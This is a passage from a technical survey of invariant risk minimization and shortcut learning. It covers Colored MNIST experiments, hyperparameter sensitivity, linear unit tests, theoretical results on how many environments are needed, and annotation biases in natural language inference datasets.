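4. Swap the colour with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% at test. Every picture has a colour, so bias prevalence is 1.

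The order of the steps matters because the colour follows the final label, not the digit. Of 100 pictures of low digits in the first environment, about 25 end up with the label 1, and about 20 of those 25 are red. A model that looks only at shape gets all 25 wrong, while a model that looks only at colour gets 20 of them right. Shape can never be more than 75% accurate, and colour is 85% accurate on average in training. These were the accuracies in 2019, with the scores of some simple rules for comparison:

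| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Rule using only colour (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

No rule can exceed 85% on new pictures from the pooled training environments, so the ERM network had probably memorised some examples as well as learning the colour rule. IRM came within about six points of the grayscale model, which receives no colour information, but it did not become fully invariant. When its output was very high or very low, the probability of the label still differed between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that there were too few such examples to correct this.

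### Changing one property at a time

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied how the dataset is built to find out when IRMv1 works. They first changed the gap in colour's reliability between the two training environments, keeping the average at 80%. IRMv1 beat ERM with any gap and rose above chance at a gap of five percentage points. As the gap widened, its test accuracy approached the 70.6% achieved by a grayscale model.

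They then made the label noise differ between environments, so that shape was no longer equally reliable in both, and kept the colour gap at ten points. When the noise differed by five points, IRMv1 scored 70.4%, slightly more than its 66.2% with equal noise. When the noise also differed by ten points, accuracy fell to about 50%, and with larger differences it fell towards the accuracy of ERM. IRMv1 apparently gives more weight to whichever feature is more stable. This is consistent with the principle of invariance, but it also means that IRMv1 can rely on the shortcut if the task signal varies more between environments.

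Other changes affected ERM more than IRMv1. The table gives test accuracies from Choe and colleagues, and colour still agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test:

| Version | ERM | IRMv1 | Grayscale model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, original noise and colours | 19.6% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Colour only 60% reliable in training | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| No label noise | 92.7% | 91.0% | 97.9% |
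| Five classes | 41.0% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| Ten classes | 39.2% | 58.6% | 71.9% |

In the row without label noise, ERM outperformed IRMv1, even though IRMv1 trained for 20 times as many steps as usual. Much of ERM's failure on Colored MNIST therefore depends on the rule that a quarter of the labels contradict the digit. Many natural datasets have much cleaner labels. However, ERM still scored five points below the grayscale model, so colour did some harm even when shape alone could determine every label.

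### How much the result depends on tuning

*DivIL* (2025) still uses the original settings for IRM on Colored MNIST, which it reports came from a random search of 50 trials. The chosen network had 390 hidden units, and the penalty weight λ was about 91,257. Training lasted 501 epochs, with the full penalty applied only after the first 190.

The search also used the test environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, report that the original experimenters chose the IRM network by its lowest accuracy across all three environments, including the test one, but set the ERM hyperparameters arbitrarily. For a fairer comparison, Kamath and colleagues ran both methods with 100 random settings and a squared-error loss. IRMv1 still had clearly lower test error than ERM, so the search alone did not explain its advantage. But when they picked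 the run with the best training objective, as someone without test data might, the test error was notably worse than that of a model that always outputs zero. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still calls tuning on test data the standard for Colored MNIST and follows it.

A penalty weight of 91,257 is unusually high. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later compared methods on many datasets, they drew the penalty weight λ at random between 0.1 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, with a default of 100. Fewer than one draw in a hundred would be that high. On Colored MNIST itself, Choe and colleagues set λ to 10,000, and a 2023 study described below set it to a million.

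The network keeps using colour if the penalty is too light, and may stop using the picture at all if it is too heavy. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent replication on GitHub, describes the latter as the most common failure: the network gives the same output for every picture, accuracy sticks at 50% and training cannot recover. It took many settings and various tricks to get test accuracy above 60%, and the result was quite unstable across random seeds.

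The timing of the penalty also matters. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) found that the original algorithm worked only if the penalty jumped to its full weight after about 200 to 300 steps. On their extended version of the dataset, no timing worked very well. Krueger and colleagues called IRM and their own method, V-REx, "quite sensitive" to such choices. They recommended raising the penalty when the network starts to overfit the training environments, which researchers can detect without test data.

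Better training procedures reduce some of this fragility. Koyama and Yamaguchi found that IRM worked fairly consistently on Colored MNIST, without a jump in the penalty, once they added batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* suggests that starting from a network trained by ERM can probably replace the delicate timing. Neither remedy provides a way to choose λ without test data.

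### Batch size and the single test environment

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, examined two conventions that most later work had copied from the original experiment. One was computing each update from all the training data at once. They compared this with batches of about 1,000 examples for seven methods from the IRM family, including V-REx and Fishr. Small batches raised average accuracy only from 67.0% to 68.4%, but they changed the ranking. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 2.5 points to 1.1, and IRMv0, which trains the classifier w instead of fixing it at 1, went from last place to roughly level with IRMv1. Some of the apparent progress between methods was therefore probably due to how well each one worked with an unsuitable training procedure. Both conditions used a penalty weight of a million, but small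 batches allowed a warm-up of 50 epochs instead of 190.

The other convention was testing only in the environment where colour is 10% reliable. A score there can mislead because a model can benefit from using colour backwards. A rule that calls every red picture 0 and every green picture 1 would score 90% using colour alone, above the 75% of the best shape rule. Zhang and colleagues instead tested each model in 19 environments, with the probability of a swapped colour running from 5% to 95%. In the usual test environment, IRM-Game (a variant that trains a separate classifier for each environment) did best, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1. The order reversed when scores were averaged over all 19 environments, with IRMv1 at 67.1%, Fishr at 67.0% and IRM-Game at 65.5%.

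ERM averaged 49.2% over the 19 environments, close to what guessing would give, but its best and worst accuracies were about 91 points apart. Guessing would have almost no such gap. Because the average alone does not show this difference, Zhang and colleagues also report the gap. For IRMv1, it was 3.4 points with full batches and 2.0 with small ones.

### Six linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) presents three problems for testing methods like IRM, much as software developers use unit tests to check one small part of a program at a time. A linear model can solve all three. By default, each problem has five inputs that carry the task signal, five that carry a shortcut, and three training environments with 10,000 examples each.

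- **Causes and effects.** This extends the earlier regression example to several causes and several effects. The noise again differs between environments, which defeats methods that match the distribution of features.
- **Cows and camels.** The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples. The animal features determine the label but are a hundred times smaller than the background features, so a model needs very large weights to use them. Gradient descent and most forms of regularisation make such weights hard to reach.
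- **Small margin.** Some inputs separate the two classes narrowly but in the same way in every environment. The others separate them widely but in a different direction in each one. A method has to accept some extra training error to get a stable rule.

The other three tests are scrambled versions, in which a fixed random rotation mixes all ten inputs. A method can therefore no longer drop the bad inputs and has to find the right combination of inputs instead.

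At test time, Aubin and colleagues shuffle the shortcut inputs between examples, which removes any relation to the label. They compared ERM and IRMv1 with two methods that use gradients. Inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA) penalises differences between the gradients of different environments, and AND-mask changes a weight only if most environments agree on the direction of the change. An "oracle" trained on data with the shortcut already shuffled shows what is achievable. These are test errors averaged over the three environments, as mean squared error for the regressions and as the share of wrong answers for the rest:

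| Test | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | AND-mask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 13.4 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Causes and effects, scrambled | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.7 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Cows and camels | 42% | 45% | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| Cows and camels, scrambled | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Small margin | 48% | 49% | 47% | 34% | 0% |
| Small margin, scrambled | 48% | 49% | 48% | 47% | 0% |

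IRMv1 came close to the oracle only on the regression problems. On the cows-and-camels problem, its error rates in the three environments were 43%, 50% and 42%. A rule that used only the shuffled background would have exactly the same error rates, so IRMv1 had apparently learned only the background.

The small number of environments is one of two features of the set-up that make these results look worse for the methods than they might otherwise be. In the small-margin problem, three environments are too few to rule out every boundary based on the five shortcut inputs. With about six, IRMv1 and AND-mask came close to a perfect score. IRMv1 also did so on the scrambled version, but AND-mask did badly there, probably because it works weight by weight and the rotation spreads the shortcut over all the inputs. On cows and camels, both methods did worse than ERM even with more environments.

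The other is tuning. Aubin and colleagues chose hyperparameters by the error on held-out data from the training environments, where the shortcut still works. This avoids using test data but favours settings that let the model keep relying on the shortcut. The results therefore depend on both the method and a selection rule that works against it, whereas the search on Colored MNIST had favoured IRM.

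Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, showed that even the success on regression was fragile. By their account, earlier experiments had set the true weights to 1, the value at which IRMv1 fixes its classifier, or had drawn them at random without varying their scale. Xiao and Madhyastha instead drew the weights from two normal distributions centred on zero, with scales of 0.35 and 0.1, and tried four combinations of noise and hidden common causes. IRMv1 beat ERM in all four at the larger scale and did worse in all four at the smaller one. Nobody knows the scale of the true weights in advance. Smaller weights also make the shortcut a weaker signal relative to its own noise, so using it harms ERM less. Because the experiment changes the scale of the weights and the strength of the shortcut together, it cannot show how much each contributes.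 Xiao and Madhyastha acknowledge that a badly tuned λ may also play a part.

### What toy problems can establish

The strongest reason to use synthetic tests is that the right answer is known. The grayscale model and the oracle show that the tasks are solvable, so a low score cannot be blamed on the difficulty of the images. Researchers can also change one property at a time, as Choe and colleagues did with label noise, whereas natural datasets usually differ in many ways at once. The tests also take little compute. Aubin and colleagues repeated their whole procedure 50 times, including the sampling of the data.

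A failure on a simple synthetic test can reveal a specific defect that would be harder to see in a network trained on photographs. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, studied a regression with one stable feature, one shortcut and two environments, so the problem can be drawn on a graph of two weights. IRMv1 requires that rescaling the output should not help, and the weights that meet this requirement form an ellipse for each environment. The two ellipses cross at four points: the correct answer, a model that always outputs zero, and two models that use the shortcut. One of the shortcut models has a lower training error than the correct answer, so IRMv1 would select it even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

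Huh and Baidya propose a different constraint, which requires the average product of output and label to be the same in every environment. In their problem, this leaves only the correct answer. But in the earlier regression example, where the noise variance v is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, this average is v(a + 2b) for a predictor aX1 + bX2. The constraint therefore holds only if a + 2b = 0, which excludes the correct answer, a = 1 and b = 0. Their analysis assumes that the labels have the same distribution in every environment, which is not true in the regression example. A fix designed on one toy problem can thus fail on an equally simple one, which is a good reason to use several tests with different assumptions.

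Passing a synthetic test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the designer of a toy problem often builds in exactly what the method needs. Colored MNIST has correct environment labels, a shortcut whose strength varies across environments, and a stable relation between shape and label. A pass shows that a method can use these conditions when they exist, but not that data from different hospitals, countries or websites will meet them. It also doesn't show that the method works for the reason its designers give. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching features across environments separately for each label could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, because the mix of digits and labels happens to be the same in every environment. Matching would fail if that mix changed.

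Toy problems also tend to have only one correct feature to learn. In *IMC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks for invariant learning typically assume one cause for each class, whereas a real system may need several because some can be hidden in any given example. A cow detector that recognises only the head, for instance, would pass a test in which every head is visible but fail when a tree hides the head. The team built six datasets of images and text on which each cause can be scored separately, and found that existing methods relied disproportionately on some causes and neglected others.

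## Mathematical results on when invariance can be learned

Each toy experiment tests a few methods with particular settings on one small problem, whereas a theorem can cover every dataset of a certain kind. Most theorems about IRM also remove the effects of tuning and chance by assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Even under these assumptions, IRM provably recovers the task signal in some problems but relies on the shortcut in others that look very similar.

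### Colored MNIST reduced to two bits

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to a label Y and two features, X1 and X2, each of which is +1 or −1. Y takes either value with equal probability. X1 represents the digit's shape and equals Y, except that its sign is flipped with probability α. X2 represents the colour and is generated from Y in the same way, but with flip probability β. Only β varies between environments.

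With α = 0.25 and training environments at β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the same rates as in Colored MNIST, IRM ignores colour, as intended, and outputs 0.5 or −0.5, the expected label given the shape. ERM follows the colour whenever colour and shape disagree. In a test environment with β = 0.9, ERM gets the sign wrong 90% of the time. Its loss, defined as half the mean squared error, is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a model that always outputs zero. IRM's loss is 0.375 in both training and test. The gradient condition behind IRMv1 gives the same predictor as the full definition of IRM.

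Now let α be 0.1 and the training values of β be 0.2 and 0.25. Shape is more reliable than colour in both environments, so the problem ought to be easier. These are the losses, where "practical IRM" means the limit of IRMv1 as the penalty weight λ grows:

| Environment | ERM | Ideal IRM | Practical IRM | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, β = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Training, β = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
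| Test, β = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

Practical IRM relies on colour more than ERM does, and its loss is higher when the colours reverse. But in ERM and both forms of IRM, the shape determines the sign of the prediction, so all three are right 90% of the time in every environment. Colour changes only their confidence, so a benchmark that measured only accuracy would not distinguish them.

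### Why the gradient condition accepts the shortcut

Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, gave Kamath and colleagues a short derivation of the bad solution. Write the predictor as w1X1 + w2X2, and let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. Rescaling the output cannot lower the loss in an environment if

w1² + w2² + 2ab·w1w2 = a·w1 + b·w2.

This has to hold for both training values of b. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2a·w1w2 = w2. If w2 = 0, then w1 is either 0 (the zero predictor) or a (the correct predictor). Otherwise w1 = 1/(2a) and w2 = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)). The square root is real only if a² is at least 1/2, so these two extra solutions exist when α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854, but not at α = 0.25. At α = 0.1 they are w1 = 0.625 and w2 = ±0.331, and the one with positive w2 has a lower training loss than the correct predictor. The four solutions correspond to the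 four that Huh and Baidya found in their regression.

The full definition of IRM excludes the extra solutions because it requires every output to equal the expected label among the examples that receive that output. The gradient condition only requires the product of output and error to average zero in each environment, so errors can cancel. For example, among examples with X1 = +1 in the environment with β = 0.2, the bad predictor outputs 0.956 when the colour agrees with the shape, and the expected label is 0.946. When the colour disagrees, the output is 0.294 and the expected label is 0.385. The predictor is slightly overconfident on 74% of these examples and underconfident on the other 26%, and the errors cancel exactly. At β = 0.25, the expected labels are 0.929 and 0.5, and the errors cancel again.

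More environments of the same kind would not help. The condition is linear in b, so a predictor that meets it at two values of β meets it at all of them, and the bad solution keeps the lowest loss as long as β averages less than about 0.28 in training. A heavier penalty makes the result worse, raising the weight on colour from about 0.25 under ERM to 0.33 as λ grows, whereas in the earlier regression example it removed the shortcut.

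The problem was less apparent when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on Colored MNIST with the same flip rates. In an ordinary network, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately. The theorem correctly predicted that IRMv1 would lose its advantage, but not how the two methods would rank in the ordinary network.

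The assumption most likely to fail in real data is that shape is exactly equally reliable in every environment. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, in which practical IRM finds the right predictor, and changed each rate by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. After this change, the only predictor they found that satisfied the gradient condition exactly was the one that always outputs zero. The change had little effect on IRMv1 while λ was small, but as λ increased, IRMv1 switched abruptly to the zero predictor. This may help explain why networks on Colored MNIST so often collapse to a constant output under a heavy penalty.

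When more than one feature is stable, ideal IRM can also select one that is of little use in other environments. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features can each be −1, 0 or 1, and the expected label given either feature is 0.3 times its value in every environment, so both are invariant. The second feature is zero less often than the first in the training environments, which makes it slightly more useful there, and IRM selects it. In other environments the second feature is almost always zero, so the predictor does no better than one that ignores its input, even though the first feature is still useful.

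### Counting shortcuts and environments

Photographs may contain many shortcuts, not just one such as colour. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many environments IRM needs as the number of shortcuts grows. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and there are task features and d_e shortcut features. Each set of features follows a normal distribution centred on the label times a mean vector. This vector and the variance are the same in every environment for the task features but differ between environments for the shortcut features. The input is a function of all these features, which can be recovered from it.

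If that function is linear and there is unlimited data from E environments, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if E is greater than d_e, apart from some degenerate cases. With d_e environments or fewer, some predictor that uses shortcuts meets the IRM constraint and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it instead.

For example, suppose there are two shortcuts, background and lighting, each with variance 1. In one country, the background and lighting features average 1 and 2 for cows, and in another they average 2 and 1, with the signs reversed for camels. Their sum averages 3 for cows in both countries, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both, and the sum looks invariant. In a third country where both features average 1 for cows, the sum would average 2 and no longer look invariant. No combination of the two shortcuts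 has the same non-zero average for cows in all three countries.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, below the threshold, a predictor that uses only shortcuts can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the invariant predictor in every environment where the shortcut signal is strong enough compared with the task signal.

The threshold fits some of the toy results. Colored MNIST has one shortcut and two training environments, which is just enough. The small-margin unit test has five shortcut inputs, and IRMv1 came close to a perfect score on it with about six environments. The theorem in the original IRM paper requires even more environments, and the number grows with the number of parameters in the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues called that requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. However, those problems had few shortcuts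 or very regular ones.

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) calls the number of environments a method needs its environment complexity. This number may be high because of the method rather than the problem. The algorithm in *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) matches feature distributions in several rounds, and the number of environments it needs provably grows only logarithmically with the number of shortcuts. The guarantee holds only for a linear model under fairly special assumptions, but it shows that IRM's failure below the threshold does not necessarily mean the task is impossible.

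Real inputs are rarely linear functions of separate features, and nobody knows how many shortcuts a photograph contains. A designer with four environments therefore cannot check whether the condition holds, though it seems unlikely to hold for natural images.

### A solution that looks invariant only near the training data

In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRMv1 can have a nearly optimal solution that fails on data far from the training examples. They draw a ball around the mean of the shortcut features for each training environment and label, making the balls large enough that together they contain nearly all the training examples. The predictor uses only the task signal inside these balls, but outside them it uses every feature, with the weights that ERM would choose.

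The share of training examples outside the balls shrinks exponentially as the number of shortcuts grows. For 100 shortcuts with variance 1 and balls of radius 14, it is at most about one in 100,000. The gradient penalty is therefore also tiny, and on the few examples outside the balls the predictor has a lower error than the invariant predictor. No realistic amount of training data would distinguish the two predictors. If the shortcut means in a new environment are far enough from all the training means, nearly every test example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations have also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

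This proves that a bad solution exists, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. A network would have to learn a sharp change in behaviour at the edge of the training data, and little in the training examples favours such a change. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them. In Colored MNIST, both colours occur in every environment, and the test images look like the training images. The construction applies more naturally to a benchmark whose test images differ from the training images in kind as well as in bias.

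### Shifts that give IRM an advantage

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many training examples ERM and IRM need to get close to the best predictor for unseen environments. The result depends on how the shortcut arose.

Under covariate shift, where P(Y|X) stays the same, ERM and IRM approach the same correct predictor. Suppose a model class contains H candidate predictors and no loss exceeds L. To come within ν of the lowest risk with probability 1 − δ, ERM needs about (8L²/ν²)·log(2H/δ) examples. For large classes, the formula for IRM is the same except that 4H replaces 2H. This difference is negligible, so neither method has a clear advantage.

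If the shortcut is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM keeps using it even with unlimited data. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear and polynomial relations and with enough varied environments, IRM can bring the squared distance between its weights and the ideal ones below ε with a number of examples that grows as 1/ε². For a polynomial of degree p in n inputs, the number of environments has to grow as n^p, so a cubic relation in ten inputs could require on the order of a thousand environments. An early version of the proof contained an error, which they corrected without changing the main findings.

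They tested the prediction on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. In all four, colour helps a model predict the label in training but can mislead it at test time.

- **Selection.** The label always matches the digit. Colours are random, but the dataset keeps most of the pictures whose colour matches the label and few of the others. ERM and IRM performed about equally well.
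- **Effect of the label.** This is the original version, in which the colour follows the noisy label. IRM did much better than ERM.
- **Common cause.** The colour indicates whether the label is one of the 25% that contradict the digit, so it helps to predict the label only in combination with the shape. IRM had an error of 0.45 and ERM 0.7, so IRM was ahead but only slightly better than guessing.
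- **Mixture.** The colour sometimes follows the label and sometimes the label noise. IRM again did better.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that many datasets labelled by people contain no features caused by the label, because the annotator assigns the label after looking at the picture. IRM and ERM would be expected to score equally on such a dataset, so equal scores would not be evidence of a badly implemented method. ERM isn't necessarily safe there, because the theorem for covariate shift assumes that every environment covers the full range of inputs and that the model class contains the correct predictor. In practice, a dataset with very few cows on sand falls far short of that coverage, and ERM may then use the background, as Nagarajan and colleagues found.

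The theorem that favours IRM also assumes that the noise in the label has the same variance everywhere. This assumption would fail for hospitals whose diagnoses differ in quality, and it fails in the regression example with noise variances of 10 and 20.

### How many domains any method needs

Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a limit that applies to every training method. Suppose E training domains come at random from some population of domains, with unlimited data from each. In the worst case, even the best method has an error that exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

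c·min{ (m − 1)/(E·h), √((m − 1)/E) },

where m is the number of distinct inputs, h measures how consistently the domains agree on the labels, and c is a constant. When agreement is weakest, halving this excess error takes four times as many domains.

In the proof, each domain has its own random version of the correct labels. More data from one domain gives a more precise estimate of that domain's version, but learning what most domains have in common requires more domains. This might describe judgements of offensive language, on which communities disagree. It describes animal photographs poorly, because the correct label for a cow is the same in every country, so the bound is probably too pessimistic for them.

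Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks have too few domains, noting that the seven datasets in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed collection have between three and six each. They also trained nine methods on Colored MNIST with more domains. With 4 domains, ERM was 67.0% accurate and IRM 55.0%. With 192, ERM reached 74.4% and IRM 72.9%, close to the 75% limit for a classifier that uses only shape. But they drew the colour-flip probability for each domain evenly between 0 and 1. With many domains, colour is therefore almost unrelated to the label in the pooled data, and ERM gains little from using it. The improvement may come more from this weak correlation than from the mechanism in the theorem. They also left the hyperparameters at their defaults, which probably lowered IRM's accuracy.

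*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, 2025) gives a more encouraging result. It defines a "domain shattering dimension" for a class of models and a family of domains, and proves that this quantity determines how many randomly chosen domains are enough for reasonably low error on every domain in the family. Any class of models that is learnable from ordinary data is also learnable in this sense. Both results assume that the domains are a random sample, but benchmark designers usually take whichever hospitals or image collections they can get, and may test on one that differs systematically from the rest.

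More domains may also reduce the number of examples needed from each. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) proposes a formula in which this number falls towards a fixed minimum as domains are added. The formula comes from an upper bound on the error, so it does not prove that any method needs that minimum.

### When a shortcut is removable in practice

The data may contain enough information to identify the task signal even when there is no practical way to find it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems. In its model, the input has d dimensions, of which k carry the task signal and the other d − k carry shortcuts.

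Identification depends mainly on how much the environments differ. Zhou and colleagues measure this by a diversity parameter γ, the largest typical difference between environments in the average value of a shortcut feature, given the task features. If the shortcuts relate to the label in the same way in every environment, the task signal cannot be identified from any amount of data. The signal can be identified, apart from rare coincidences, if the differences between environments cover every shortcut direction. That takes at least d − k + 1 environments, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found for IRM. Full coverage is only a sufficient condition here, so fewer environments may be enough if the shortcuts vary in a simpler way.

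If every shortcut direction varies enough, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to k(d − k)/(E·γ²), where E is the number of environments and γ measures their diversity. Doubling E halves the number of examples needed per environment, while doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. A few very different hospitals could therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

The difficulty in finding the signal is computational. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single task direction that an exhaustive search can find from a moderate amount of data. They prove that no fast algorithm can do the same, assuming that a related problem, finding a few relevant inputs among many, is hard. Two environments are enough for such a case, so the difficulty does not come from a shortage of environments. The proof concerns the worst problems rather than typical ones.

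Efficient recovery is possible under the model's other assumptions if any one of four conditions holds:

- The task signal involves only a few of the inputs.
- Some easily computed measure of the differences between environments clearly separates the task directions from the shortcut directions.
- Simple statistics, such as correlations with the label, change between environments for the shortcuts but not for the task signal.
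- The task features and shortcuts are uncorrelated within each environment, so it is possible to test them one at a time.

Colored MNIST roughly meets the third condition, which may be one reason it is easier than natural data. In tests on synthetic data, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of task features an algorithm identified correctly from 20% to 100%. In another comparison, using ten times as much data increased this share from 70% to 100%.

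The evidence from photographs is weaker. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, worst-group accuracy for IRM rose from 74% in a "low diversity" version to 86% in a "high diversity" one. For ERM, which does not use environments, it rose more, from 68% to 84%. The high-diversity version also had a weaker bias overall, which would help any method.

The theory also assumes normal distributions and task features that have the same distribution in every environment. The second assumption fails if the cows in two countries are mostly of different breeds, even if both breeds are equally easy to recognise.

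### Using theorems to design a benchmark

The designer of a synthetic benchmark can build in the assumptions of a theorem and then break them one at a time. Based on the two-bit model, the designer could vary the reliability of both the task signal and the shortcut, and report loss alongside accuracy. Based on the results on environment counts, the designer could add environments until they outnumber the shortcuts. If a method still fails, a lack of environments is unlikely to be the reason.

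Whether an invariant predictor is optimal also depends on the choice of test environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi's *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (2020) proves that an invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case loss if every allowed environment has an allowed counterpart in which the non-invariant part of the input adds no information about the label. For a picture of a dog on grass, the counterpart could be the same dog in front of a green screen in a studio, with the same light and wind. If the allowed environments include only animals in their natural habitats, the background always adds information, and a model that ignores it is not optimal. If they include complete darkness, the animal's appearance no longer predicts the label as it does in the light, and no predictor is of much use.

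With natural data, the designer cannot verify most of these conditions. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which the environments lie along a continuous path. Only the reliability of colour changes along the first quarter of the path, and only the reliability of shape changes after that. Even infinitely many training environments from the first quarter would not reveal that the reliability of shape changes later. They prove that almost any two environments are enough for ideal IRM if there are finitely many inputs and the distributions vary smoothly in a strict mathematical sense, but hospitals or websites may not vary in that way.

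Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between the training environments, as a partial check. Very little variation would be a reason to collect more diverse data before blaming the training method. Even large variation does not rule out shortcuts that are stable in training and change only at test.

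## One language task at three levels of realism

Dranker and colleagues trained models with ERM and IRMv1 on three versions of the same task: constructed data with a constructed bias, real sentences with an artificial bias, and real sentences with a naturally occurring bias. On test examples where the shortcut pointed to a wrong label, IRMv1 outperformed ERM by 100 percentage points in the first version, about four in the second, and two and a half in the third.

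### Natural language inference and its biases

In natural language inference (NLI), a model classifies the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Two large datasets dominate this research. SNLI is based on photo captions, and MNLI covers several genres. For both, paid crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

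Hypothesis bias comes from the workers' habits, such as adding "not" to write a contradiction. For the premise "Three bikers stop in town", a worker might write "The bikers didn't stop in the town". A model that relies on negation would wrongly label "A woman isn't wearing any shoes" a contradiction when the premise describes a barefoot woman reading a book. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. Among the many other clues, long hypotheses tended to be neutral, and those containing "cat" tended to be contradictions, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

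Overlap bias is a correlation between entailment and shared words. The premise "It is most natural" contains every word of the hypothesis "It is natural" and entails it. "Don't be a cynic" also contains every word of "Be a cynic" but does not entail it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI training examples in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and non-entailment in 261.

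### A toy version with single letters

In the toy version, the premise and the hypothesis are each the letter a or b. The premise entails the hypothesis if the two letters match. Neither letter alone predicts the label, so a model has to compare them, as in real NLI. Dranker and colleagues then flipped a quarter of the training labels and added a second letter to each hypothesis, normally d for entailment and c for non-entailment. This letter agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. At test time, it always pointed to the wrong label, and no labels were flipped.

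A rule that uses only the extra letter should be right 85% of the time in training and never at test. A rule that compares the original letters should score 75% and 100%. The trained networks came very close to these figures:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| IRM | 75.4% | 100.0% |

The test labels here have no noise, which makes the gap as wide as possible. If they were as noisy as the training labels, as they are in Colored MNIST, a model that compared the letters perfectly would score 75% instead of 100%.

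### Artificial tokens in real sentences

For the second version, Dranker and colleagues put one of three artificial tokens in front of each SNLI hypothesis. Each token stood for one label. The token matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, and in the remaining examples it was one of the other two at random. The model was BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text. A reference model, trained on SNLI without tokens, shows what accuracy is possible without the shortcut. These are the test accuracies:

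| Model | Token right in 80% | Token right in 33% | Token never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

A model that used only the token would score 33% in the middle column and zero in the last, so ERM was clearly using the sentences as well. IRM was still affected by the tokens, as it closed only 44% of the gap between ERM and the reference model in the last column. IRM had a similar lead, between 4.0 and 6.2 points, with three other sets of tokens made of ordinary words that do not occur in SNLI.

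### Sorting natural examples with a biased model

Natural biases are harder to vary because nobody can remove a writer's habits from a sentence. Dranker and colleagues therefore left the sentences unchanged and varied which examples went into each environment. To sort the examples, they trained biased models that received only the shortcut as input. For hypothesis bias, they used a BERT model given only the hypothesis, which reached 70% accuracy on the SNLI test set. For overlap bias, they used a small network given measures of overlap and similarity between the two sentences, which reached only 48% accuracy on MNLI.

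The procedure for hypothesis bias had four steps:

1. Train the biased model on three quarters of the training data and let it score the remaining quarter. Repeat this for each quarter, so that no example gets its score from a model that may have memorised it.
2. Classify an example as unbiased if the scores for the three labels are nearly equal. The measure is half the sum of their absolute differences from one third, and the threshold is 0.205.
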